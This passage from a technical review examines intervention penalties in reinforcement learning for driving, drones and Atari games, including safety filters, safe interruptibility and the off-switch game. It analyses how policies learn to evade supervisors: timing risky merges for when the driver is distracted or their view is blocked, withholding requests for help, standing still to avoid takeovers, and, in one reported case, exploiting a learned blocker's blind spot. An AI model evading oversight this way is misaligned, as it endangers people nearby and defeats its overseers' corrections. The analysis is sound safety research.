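The main theorem has two parts. One limits how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of any other policy $\pi^*$, such as the best safe one:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

$V$ is the value from the starting position in the original problem, without the filter. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would ever propose an action the filter rejects, weighted so that early rejections count more. $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from imperfect training, measured in the surrogate problem.

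With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 200. If the filter would reject an action of $\pi^*$ with probability 0.001, the learned policy loses at most 0.2 points out of 100, plus $\varepsilon$. The limit rises to 10 points at a probability of 0.05. At 0.5 it reaches all 100 points, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

The weighting makes $P$ roughly the probability of a rejection within a random stretch of driving that lasts 100 steps on average, not within a whole trip. If the car takes ten steps per second, the stretch averages ten seconds, so at a steady rate a probability of 0.001 corresponds to one rejection in nearly three hours and 0.05 to one in about three minutes. A filter that would reject the best driver's actions once every three minutes could reduce the reward by a tenth of what is achievable.

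The argument for this bound resembles the one for the simple condition. A policy's surrogate value is never higher than its real value. In the surrogate problem, $\pi^*$ loses at most 101 points (the 100 points of future reward and the penalty) each time the filter stops it, so its surrogate value is at least $V^{\pi^*} - 101\,P(\pi^*)$. The learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best surrogate value, so its real value is at least $V^{\pi^*} - 101\,P(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$. Wagener and colleagues round 101 up to 200 to simplify the formula. Without the rounding, the two losses are about 0.1 and 5 points.

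The loss can be zero apart from $\varepsilon$, for example if $\pi^*$ is perfectly safe and the filter uses the least risky backup policy with exact risk estimates and a threshold of zero. Wagener and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the filter will sometimes reject actions the best policy would take.

### How safe it is without the filter

The other part of the theorem limits the learned policy's own risk of ending up in an unsafe state after the filter has gone:

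$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\;2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting position $s_0$. The number $\sigma$ allows for errors in this estimate and is zero if the estimate errs only on the cautious side. If the backup policy has a risk of 0.01, both $\sigma$ and the threshold $\eta$ are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the learned policy has a risk of at most 0.03.

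The bound weakens quickly when training is less careful. The shortfall $\varepsilon$ is measured in points of reward, and here it counts directly as probability. Even a policy that gets 99 of a possible 100 points has a shortfall of one point, so the bound allows a risk of 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is just as sensitive to the threshold. At a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the threshold by 100, so a threshold of 0.01 is enough to make the bound vacuous.

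In theory, a larger penalty helps if the shortfall $\varepsilon$ stays the same. For a penalty of size $R$, the last term of the safety bound is $\varepsilon/R$, and the factor in the loss of reward is $R + 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduces the last term from 1 to 0.1 and increases the loss factor only from 101 to 110. However, Wagener and colleagues note that very large penalties make the learner's estimates noisy, which would make the surrogate problem harder to solve and could increase $\varepsilon$.

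### A way out of every state

For a perfectly trained policy, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, as long as it is greater than zero. Wagener and colleagues prove in Proposition 6 that, with any such penalty, the filter never overrides an optimal policy of the surrogate problem if every state has at least one action that the filter accepts.

The proof shows how to improve any policy that sometimes proposes an action the filter rejects. Replacing that action with an accepted one in the same state avoids the penalty and lets the policy go on to collect rewards that are zero or more. The new policy is strictly better, so the original was not optimal. With a penalty of zero, the replacement would still be at least as good, but an optimal policy could also propose rejected actions in states where it expected no further reward. In theory, then, the explicit penalty only breaks ties between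 equally good policies, and ending the episode is otherwise enough to make rejected actions suboptimal.

Proposition 6 implies that the car will avoid overrides, but not necessarily that it will wait. It is therefore consistent with the merging example, where the car needed a penalty of nearly 16 points before it would wait. In that example, 20 per cent of forced merges ended in an override, whatever the car did after committing itself. If the car can still back out just before the filter would act, it can force its way in most of the time, give up the merge in the remaining cases and never trigger an override.

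SAILR's rule guarantees an acceptable action, because the least risky action in a state can't be riskier than the backup policy. Other filters may offer no such way out. Wagener and colleagues give a small example, which fits a car behind a slow lorry before a blind crest. Staying behind earns nothing. Overtaking earns 1 point straight away, but leads to a state in which the filter rejects every action. With a penalty $R$ one step later, overtaking is worth

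$$1 - \gamma R$$

At a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1, that comes to 0.01. Overtaking is still better than staying behind, so the policy overtakes every time and the filter has to intervene. Without the filter, the policy would drive into the unsafe state every time.

A penalty of 1.02 would be enough to stop this, but the required penalty grows with the delay, so no single penalty is large enough for every possible road. If the override comes $T$ steps after the decision, the penalty has to exceed $1/\gamma^T$, which is 2.7 points at 100 steps and about 150 at 500.

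The requirement is harder to meet with a human supervisor. If someone takes over because other drivers are queuing behind, or grabs the wheel a moment too late, no action by the policy would have prevented the takeover. A backup policy may also have options that the learner lacks. Wagener and colleagues mention an external kill switch, and another example would be a person who can steer when the policy controls only the pedals. In such cases they must also assume that the learner could have avoided every override it might meet.

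### Two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks, neither involving a car. They compared it with three methods that limit the risk of becoming unsafe to 0.01: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that adjusts a penalty on unsafe states during training, and that same penalty method with a learned filter.

In one task, a point-like robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle with a radius of 5, but has to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, which puts much of the circle out of bounds. The backup policy brakes until the robot stops. Three versions of the method estimate this policy's risk, one with a neural network, one with an exact model of the robot, and one with a model that has half the correct mass. Over ten random seeds, all three versions earned more reward and were safer after training than the comparison methods, and had fewer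 violations during training.

The other task was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed and must keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1. Over eight seeds, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the comparison methods and performed about as well as CPO afterwards.

Of the two filters for the half-cheetah, the simpler one predicted the height one step ahead and intervened if it would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. It prevented every violation in training, but the policies it produced were consistently unsafe without it. The other filter planned 16 steps ahead and produced policies that were consistently safe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simpler filter often intervened when no acceptable action was left. A falling half-cheetah may be unable to recover one step before it leaves the range, like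 the car that has pulled out before the crest.

In the half-cheetah experiments, they also varied the size of the penalty. Larger penalties led to safer policies with lower rewards, as the theory suggests, and the policies became safe earlier in training. With the planning filter, any penalty above zero was enough to make the policy safe, whereas the simple filter needed a relatively large one. This fits Proposition 6 well and is perhaps the most useful result for anyone choosing a penalty. If a policy becomes safe only under a very large penalty, the filter may be acting too late.

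The main experiments used penalties of 2 for the point robot and 0.1 for the half-cheetah instead of the theorem's 1. At full speed on the circle, the point robot earns 10 points per step, so its penalty was only a fifth of one step's reward. The loss of future reward must have discouraged interventions far more than the penalty did.

The safety bound can't explain most of these results. The researchers set the threshold at 0.08 with the neural-network estimate, which makes the second term of the bound 8, and at 0.2 with the planning filter, which makes it 20. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative in both cases. Only the model-based versions for the point robot used a threshold of zero. The policies were safer than the theorem guarantees, probably in part because the filters were more cautious than the theory requires. They counted a cost that grew as the robot approached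 the boundary, rather than only when it crossed. When the researchers removed this margin in the point-robot task, only the version with the exact model still combined high reward with safe training.

### A fixed penalty or a limit on the rate

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can set a limit on the intervention rate and let the training find the price. The policy maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ points per intervention. After each round of training, the price changes according to how far the measured rate $k$ is from the limit $d$:

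$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(k - d)\}$$

The step size $\beta$ sets how quickly the penalty changes. Wagener and colleagues compare their method with one that adjusts its penalty in this way, using a step size of 0.05, but its limit applies to unsafe states, not interventions.

For the merging car, suppose the limit is 5 per cent. The penalty per intervention starts at zero, so the car forces its way in and the supervisor interrupts 20 per cent of merges. The penalty rises by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 per round and passes the critical 15.8 points after about 2,100 rounds. The car then waits, the intervention rate drops to 1 per cent and the penalty falls by 0.002 per round until the car starts forcing its way in again. From then on the car switches between forcing and waiting, and forces its way in during about 21 per cent of rounds. The average intervention rate is 5 per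 cent, as required, and the average task reward is about 7.6.

A fixed penalty can't produce this outcome here, because it makes the car either force every merge or wait every time (except at exactly 15.8 points, where both are equally good). The limit is also easier to choose, because an engineer can interpret one intervention per thousand kilometres directly, while a penalty of 15.8 points is meaningful only relative to a particular task reward. With a limit, training also adjusts the penalty to the supervisor, settling on a lower value for one who interrupts forced merges more often, so nobody has to work out the threshold.

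The penalty also adapts to bad supervision. If an inattentive supervisor interrupts only 5 per cent of forced merges, the car already meets the limit, so the penalty stays at zero and the car forces every merge. If a nervous supervisor interrupts 20 per cent of merges, whether forced or not, no policy can meet the limit, so the penalty keeps growing and the task reward counts for less and less.

The back-and-forth in the example is a mild form of a known difficulty. The policy is adapting to a penalty that keeps changing in response to it, and with neural networks this can become unstable. Wagener and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring a fixed penalty, since any ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the surrogate problem. They also object that a changing penalty on unsafe states doesn't keep the robot safe while it is still learning.

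The experiments by Wagener and colleagues can't show which approach is better for interventions. CPO and the basic penalty-adjusting method ran without a filter, so the filter alone could account for most of SAILR's advantage in training violations. An earlier method by Turchetta and colleagues would be a closer comparison. It also intervenes during training and discourages actions that cause interventions, but it uses a constrained learning algorithm. Wagener and colleagues call it the closest to their own method, but did not include it in their experiments.

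## Ways to avoid interventions without driving better

A fixed penalty and a limit on the intervention rate both leave open how the car reduces its interventions. One way is to avoid any manoeuvre that a supervisor might interrupt. Suppose the merging car can also stay at the junction and never join the road. This earns 0 points and never leads to a takeover, so the three options are worth

$$\text{force: } 10 - 0.20p \qquad \text{wait: } 7 - 0.01p \qquad \text{stay: } 0$$

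Forcing is the best option until the penalty reaches about 15.8 points. Waiting for a larger gap is then best until the penalty reaches 700, where waiting is also worth 0. The designer can therefore choose from a wide range of penalties.

A nervous driver makes the range much narrower. If the driver interrupts a further 10 per cent of all merges, however well the car carries them out, the rates become 30 per cent for forced merges and 11 per cent for patient ones. The lower end stays at 15.8 because the difference between the rates hasn't changed, but the upper end falls to 7/0.11, about 64. If the driver interrupts a further 44 per cent rather than 10, the range disappears, and as the penalty rises the car goes straight from forcing its way in to never merging.

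Limiting the intervention rate has a similar effect. With the nervous driver, even patient merges have an intervention rate above a limit of 5 per cent, so training raises the penalty to about 64 points. The car then merges on about 45 per cent of occasions and stays put on the others, which brings the average intervention rate down to 5 per cent.

The designer can counter this by penalising the car for standing still. In Wu and colleagues' left-turn task, a car that never moves loses a discounted total of 100 points. If staying at the junction were worth −100 instead of 0, the upper end of the range would rise from 700 to 10,700, or from 64 to about 970 with the nervous driver.

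A reward for progress may not be enough to keep a car from stopping early to avoid interventions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, consider a reward for the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and doesn't start the others. If there is a difficult merge at the halfway point, the car that stops there also avoids any takeovers in the merge, so adding an intervention penalty makes stopping the higher-scoring choice.

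Human supervisors can also interrupt excessive caution. Wu and colleagues expect people to step in when a policy is stuck in a poor habit as well as when it is about to do something catastrophic. If the supervisor takes over from more than 1 per cent of cars that stay at the junction, staying incurs more penalties than patient merging, so raising the penalty cannot make staying the better option. With the nervous driver, the threshold is 11 per cent. A safety filter is unlikely to correct this behaviour, because a stationary car rarely breaks a safety rule.

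In the extreme case, a car avoids interventions by not moving at all. *HAIM-DRL* and Li and colleagues both report this in simulated driving, where cars trained with a constant takeover penalty stayed at their starting points. Li and colleagues trained without a task reward, so their result is weaker evidence about cars that are rewarded for moving.

Milder caution is harder to notice. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) lists several over-cautious ways to drive, such as going slowly on a motorway, stopping at a give-way sign when the main road is clear, staying behind a slow lorry when the next lane is free, and stopping at a green light. A supervisor might tolerate any of these. Suppose an unnecessary stop loses the policy 1 point for the delay and reduces the chance of a takeover from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The policy then scores higher on average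 by stopping if the penalty for a takeover exceeds 100 points.

Knox and colleagues suggest a test for such cases. The designer takes a recorded drive with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the behaviour, and compares the total rewards. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. With an intervention penalty, the designer also has to estimate the probability that the supervisor would have interrupted the edited drive.

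### What a takeover should cost

The test is one of Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks for reward functions. Another checks whether a reward term measures an outcome people care about or only guides the policy towards one. A takeover is partly an outcome, since it takes some effort from the driver, but designers mostly penalise it as a sign of danger. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, including the risk of death, which the US Department of Transportation valued at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. On that scale, a few seconds of a driver's attention are worth very little. Most of a large takeover penalty must therefore be a proxy for harm, and a policy can reduce the penalty without reducing the harm.

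Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping terms and reporting both. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used reward shaping. Of the eight they examined most closely, none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Wu and colleagues do better by excluding the intervention penalty from the rewards they report.

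A reward function can also be checked on pairs of drives that people would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and found that seven of nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. A similar check for the left-turn study compares a takeover that stops the car safely with a collision. Wu and colleagues deduct 10 points for either. If the human completes the turn after taking over, the run gains 10 points, so the takeover correctly scores higher than the collision. But if the human first waits at a standstill for one second, the speed term deducts another 50 points, and a collision that ends the run at once would score higher. A smaller takeover penalty would not fix this, because the speed term causes most of the problem.

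Equal penalties can also favour the wrong manoeuvre. Suppose one way of turning leads to a takeover in 30 per cent of runs and never to a collision. A faster way leads to a takeover in 5 per cent and a collision in another 5 per cent. If the speed term is left out and the human completes the turn after every takeover, the two are worth

$$\text{slow: } 10 - 0.30 \times 10 = 7 \qquad \text{fast: } 0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 8.5$$

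The policy would choose the fast turn, which leads to a collision in one of twenty runs. It would choose the slow turn only if the penalty for a collision were more than 40 points.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each of the nine reward functions rated driving no better than staying parked. Even the strictest function rated driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

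The same method can set the size of a takeover penalty. The designer asks how many takeovers people would accept to prevent one collision, and sets the collision penalty to that many times the takeover penalty. If people would accept 1,000 takeovers, and the car waits to merge only once the takeover penalty reaches 16 points, the collision penalty should be 16,000 points.

With penalties this large, a policy early in training may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem for collision penalties, and it also arises with takeovers. If a supervisor interrupts 80 per cent of the early policy's patient merges, each merge is worth $7 - 0.8p$ on average. This is negative for any penalty $p$ above 8.75 points, but the trained car needs a penalty of at least 15.8. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a reasonably good policy, or with a small collision penalty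 that rises to its full value as the driving improves. A takeover penalty could rise in the same way.

### Learning one driver's tolerance

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* treats an intervention as a sign that the car has departed from its mentor's preferences at that moment. A policy that learns to avoid interventions therefore learns those preferences, which may be more or less strict than good driving requires.

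The owner of a private car may want that. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites evidence from everyday driving that people commonly take over without being asked. It proposes matching the car's driving style to the driver's preferences so that they take over less often, but acknowledges that reducing interventions also reduces the driver's freedom and may affect safety. Pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents also have a stake in how the car drives, according to Knox and colleagues, but they cannot take over.

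The policy is not penalised for harm that the supervisor misses unless the task reward accounts for it. Suppose 40 per cent of forced merges endanger the car behind, and the supervisor interrupts half of those, or 20 per cent of all forced merges. When a van blocks the supervisor's view, the supervisor interrupts only 2 per cent of forced merges. With a penalty of 20 points, a forced merge beside a van is worth 9.6 points, compared with 6.8 for waiting. The policy learns to wait when the supervisor has a clear view and to force its way in beside vans. Interventions become rare, but the merges beside vans are as dangerous as before. The policy can learn this without any information about the supervisor, because it only has to learn that merges beside vans rarely lead to a penalty.

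A program learning to play Atari games has exploited a gap of this kind. Saunders and colleagues had people block the program's catastrophic actions while it learned. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports that the program learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. The blind-spot example, with a human supervisor in a car, is inferred from the policy's incentives rather than observed.

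The supervisor needn't be the only source of information about harm. If the car's sensors record that another driver braked hard, the task reward can include a penalty for it even if the supervisor didn't notice. Different supervisors also miss different things, so training with several would penalise more harms. Adding supervisors doesn't help with harms that none of them can see from the driver's seat.

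Even without any learned blind spot, the supervisor's habits can make the intervention rate a poor guide to safety. Knox and colleagues point out that safety drivers who take over earlier can reduce the distance between disengagements while increasing the distance between collisions. In *HAIM-DRL*, one participant tried supervising with a few long takeovers and with frequent takeovers, and the frequent takeovers produced a policy with a higher success rate. A single participant is weak evidence, but choosing the method with fewer takeovers would have produced the worse policy.

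### Penalising requests for help

Some takeovers begin with a request from the car. If the policy controls when to send these requests, penalising every takeover gives it an incentive not to send them.

Suppose the car is approaching roadworks and will need rescuing with probability $f$. If it asks for help, it incurs the penalty $p$ for certain. If it drives on and an attentive driver steps in whenever necessary, the expected penalty is $fp$, which is lower than $p$ unless the car is certain to need rescuing. Driving on leaves the driver to notice the problem without a warning that would have given them more time to respond.

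A penalty on takeovers may still discourage a policy from asking for help when the driver is inattentive. Suppose the driver takes over only when asked, and the rewards are those of the left-turn study, with 10 points for finishing and −10 for a takeover or collision. (The policy in that study could not ask for help.) Asking earns $10 - 10 = 0$ if the human finishes the task. If $f$ is the probability that driving on ends in a collision, driving on earns $10(1-f) - 10f = 10 - 20f$ on average. The policy therefore asks only when a collision is more likely than not.

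A designer could charge less for a requested takeover than for an unrequested one. If a request costs $r$ points and an attentive driver is on board, asking is better when

$$f > \frac{r}{p}$$

With a penalty of 1 for each takeover it requests and 20 for any other takeover, the policy makes a request when the chance of needing rescue exceeds 5 per cent. If requests carried no penalty, it would make one whenever there was any chance of needing rescue, and the driver would end up handling every awkward junction. This is the best argument for penalising requests, but it supports a penalty based on the inconvenience to the driver, not the much larger penalty for a rescue.

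The case for this problem rests on argument, and whether the problem arises depends on how the car is built. In many designs, a separate monitor could make requests according to fixed rules, for example when lane markings disappear. The policy then couldn't directly suppress a justified request, but it might still learn to avoid roads with faded markings, which could be sensible or another form of excessive caution.

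### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

An intervention can discourage useful behaviour even without a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. An outdoor job therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot has a reason to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A penalty for each shutdown would give it an even stronger reason to stay inside.

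Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They also want agents not to learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button, or to seek them. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it estimates the value of the next state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the best action available there, whatever actually happens next. Its target for the present action is

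$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that follows, even if an interruption imposes it. Suppose the policy's best action in the next state is worth 8 points, but the supervisor stops the car, which is worth 2. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning's target is 7.6 and Sarsa's is 1.9. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update.

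Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis to many kinds of override. Methods that compare the total reward of whole policies, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce reward. They can do so by proposing different actions or by steering towards situations in which overrides are less restrictive. Q-learning has no incentive to do either. Their proof assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action the agent actually carries out, so it does not cover an intervention penalty, which also depends on whether someone intervened.

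The difference comes from what the designer believes about the task reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is correct and that interruptions would distort it. Designers who add an intervention penalty usually think that it is incomplete and that interventions reveal what is missing. The robot isn't at fault when it is shut down because of rain, so these are false interventions that a good learner should ignore. A driver who stops a dangerous merge gives the car information it should use. Real supervisors intervene for both kinds of reason, so a designer would ideally penalise the interventions that correct bad driving and make the policy indifferent to the others.

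Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories from the data is likely to introduce a bias. This applies to deleting false interventions with the Twizy's "undo" command. If the drivers who wanted to pass appeared mostly on one bend, the car would have less data from that bend. An earlier proposal by Armstrong would compensate the agent for the reward it loses in an interruption, which is the opposite of a penalty.

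Safe interruptibility also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so an interruption can't always take effect. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance that an interruption fails can be $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a situation, which is 10 per cent on the hundredth visit and 1 per cent on the ten-thousandth. If a supervisor interrupted on every visit, about 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions would have no effect. This would be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a car approaching a cyclist. On the road, the supervisor prevents the collision from which Q-learning would have learned, and a penalty provides a negative signal in its place.

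### Interventions as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot is trying to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose a merge has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Merging at once is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the car waits for the human to decide, and the human knows which case applies, the human allows only the good merge, so waiting is worth 7 points on average, 6 more than merging at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting if the human chooses rationally, and that it gains if it is also unsure whether its plan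 is good or bad.

In this game, the car loses nothing by being switched off, because the human stops only harmful plans. But if an intervention penalty takes away $p$ points whenever the human stops the car, waiting is worth $7 - 0.3p$. Once the penalty exceeds 20 points, which is the harm the human would have prevented, waiting is worth less than merging without giving the human a choice. In general, if the plan has positive expected value, bypassing the human becomes better when the penalty exceeds the average harm of the plans that the human would stop. Setting a takeover penalty higher than the harm it represents, in order to make a car more careful, could therefore make the car less careful if it can choose whether to allow takeovers.

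Human error weakens the case for waiting even without a penalty. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth $7 - 13e$ and stops being better than merging at once when $e$ reaches 46 per cent. A car that is certain its plan is good should bypass a human who has any chance of making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's goal of driving there safely is already clear, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

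For a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the gain from waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more useful when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend on the plan's value, and less useful when the human often overrules a robot that has good reason to be confident.

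A robot that is less confident than it should be does less useful work, so more uncertainty isn't always better. For example, a car that doubted every merge would keep asking its driver for permission. The human's decision is also the only source of information in the off-switch game, whereas a real car has many. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of error.

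### When the policy can influence the supervisor

A policy that treats interventions as evidence and one that simply avoids penalties may drive similarly. If a supervisor stops forced merges because they are dangerous, both policies have a reason to wait. They differ when a car can make an intervention less likely without driving better, because only the policy that avoids penalties benefits from doing so.

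If a policy's input includes images from a cabin camera, it could learn to wait while the driver is watching the road and force merges while the driver is distracted. Suppose the driver interrupts 20 per cent of forced merges when watching the road but only 2 per cent when looking at a phone. With a penalty of 20 points per interruption, a forced merge incurs an average penalty of 4 points when the driver is watching and 0.4 points when the driver is on the phone. A very abrupt merge could also avoid the penalty by finishing before the driver has time to react.

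If the policy can't perceive or affect the supervisor, even indirectly by changing what the supervisor can see of the road, it can avoid takeovers only by changing how it drives. It may still become too cautious, but it can't resist oversight. A policy that controls only steering and pedals also can't disable a separate override. With discounting, the policy would gain very little by preparing to prevent a takeover many seconds away.

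These arguments are about incentives, and the experiments that support them used much simpler settings than driving. Langlois and Everitt describe tests by Leike and colleagues in which Sarsa took changes to its actions into account while Q-learning ignored them.

A designer can reduce the incentive by keeping the cabin camera out of the policy's input. The policy then can't use the camera to time risks for when the driver looks away, but it also can't use it to slow down or ask for help earlier when the driver is distracted. A separate monitor could use the camera to trigger those precautions, as long as the policy can't infer from the monitor's output that the driver has stopped watching.

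## Simulator experiments with human takeovers

An experiment has to compare two versions of training that differ only in the intervention penalty to separate the penalty's effect from that of the human's corrections. Simulators suit this comparison because the trained policies can drive without a supervisor and crash without hurting anyone. However, most published comparisons keep the penalty in every human-guided version and vary something else.

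### Blocked moves in Atari games

Later work on driving borrowed its basic design from an experiment with video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn Atari games without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

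Saunders and Sastry watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the program chose a catastrophic move, they blocked it, substituted a safe one and replaced the reward for that step with a penalty. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and the Blocker supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

Unsupervised programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under supervision, programs learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames.

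In a comparison version, the program still lost reward for a catastrophe, but nobody blocked its catastrophic actions after the first hours. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward the program could earn, so it could never come out ahead by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the software limited every reward and penalty to one point, which makes that test weaker. The program became much safer than an unsupervised one, but in all three games it kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

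In Pong the cause seems to have been forgetting. Once the program avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no examples of what happens there. The network keeps changing as it learns other things, and eventually it rates the forbidden move highly enough to try it again. Saunders and colleagues checked this by counting how often the supervised program attempted a catastrophe. The rate was 0.012 times per episode while the program was still learning, 0.003 with learning switched off, and zero when it also stopped making random moves. A driving policy could have the same problem, since it receives fewer penalties the better it drives.

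Both versions include the penalty, so the comparison measures the effect of blocking, but Pong offers some indirect evidence about the penalty. Early on, the program attempted a catastrophe in about one observation in 166, and after 200,000 frames in around one in 100,000. The penalty is the most likely reason the attempts became rare, because the ordinary game gives the program no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen, and the supervisor's substitute move kept the paddle out of the zone whatever the program proposed.

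In the Atari game Road Runner, the penalty failed because the Blocker missed some deaths. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the program found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not intervene, presumably because it had seen few examples of that position, so the program received no penalty. The failure was partly due to mistakes in the human labels. After 20 minutes spent correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, the retrained version reduced the death rate twentyfold.

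Saunders and colleagues also estimated how the human workload would grow. The supervisor's time is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. For Pong that was

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

If the program had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Road driving is closer to this case. At the 47,000 kilometres per disengagement mentioned earlier, 120 takeovers would require about 5.6 million kilometres of driving.

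The games were also easier than driving because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. They point out that some catastrophes in driving can't be avoided that late.

### A drone that crashed without its rescuer

Wang and colleagues applied the idea, previously used in games, to a simulated drone and added imitation learning. The drone had to cross a 10-metre square of walls and buckets. They generated 100 layouts, trained on 90 and tested on the other 10.

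The expert in this experiment was mostly a program. People supervised a half-trained drone from a keyboard for 50,000 frames, and a classifier learned from this when to intervene. During interventions, a route planner with full knowledge of the obstacles flew the drone. At the drone's ten decisions per second, 50,000 frames would be about 83 minutes of human supervision, while supervising all million frames of training would have taken almost 28 hours. The simulated expert prevented about 95 per cent of collisions. Wang and colleagues discarded the episodes with the remaining collisions so that the drone learned about danger only through interventions.

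They trained one version of the drone with the intervention penalty alone and another with the penalty plus a term for copying the expert. For comparison, they trained a third version by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty for actual collisions, and two more by copying alone. One of these used behaviour cloning, and the other used DAgger, which lets the learner fly and records what the expert would have done in the same situations. The table gives the share of test flights without the expert that ended in a collision, averaged over the last five evaluations.

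| Training | Intervention penalty | Copies the expert | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | Yes | 40% |
| DAgger | No | Yes | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | No | 22.5% |
| Penalty alone | Yes | No | 42% |
| Penalty and copying | Yes | Yes | 0% |

The drone trained with the penalty alone is the most informative case because its intervention rate did not reveal how often it would crash without the expert. Wang and colleagues considered its reward and intervention rate acceptable when the expert was on board, but on its own it crashed in 42 per cent of flights, almost twice as often as a drone that had learned from real collisions. It had not learned how to get out of trouble because it had not been trained to copy the expert.

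The last two rows differ only in the copying, so they show that copying was essential. The table doesn't show whether the penalty was also essential, because it includes no drone that learned from the task reward and copied the expert without being penalised for interventions. Behaviour cloning and DAgger come closest, but they ignore the task reward, which could explain their higher collision rates.

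The drone trained with both kept further from obstacles than the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which took riskier routes for more reward. Its intervention rate fell below 1 per cent but never reached zero, because the expert sometimes intervened when the drone could have avoided the obstacle alone.

Wang and colleagues then trained a real 1.6-kilogram drone with a human operator, starting from the simulated policy and 100,000 frames of human flying. The intervention rate fell substantially, but less than in simulation, probably because of noisier sensors and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds. For safety reasons, they never tested the drone without the operator. The evidence that it flew better is therefore mainly the lower intervention rate. In simulation, the crashes had not shown up in that rate, although this drone did copy its operator.

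### Two traffic tasks with a simulated human

Wu and colleagues adapted both of these designs to driving and compared them with their own method, PHIL-TD3, on two tasks in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The first task is the left turn described earlier. In the second, the car is in heavy motorway traffic and the policy controls only the steering. A penalty for abrupt steering changes replaces the speed term.

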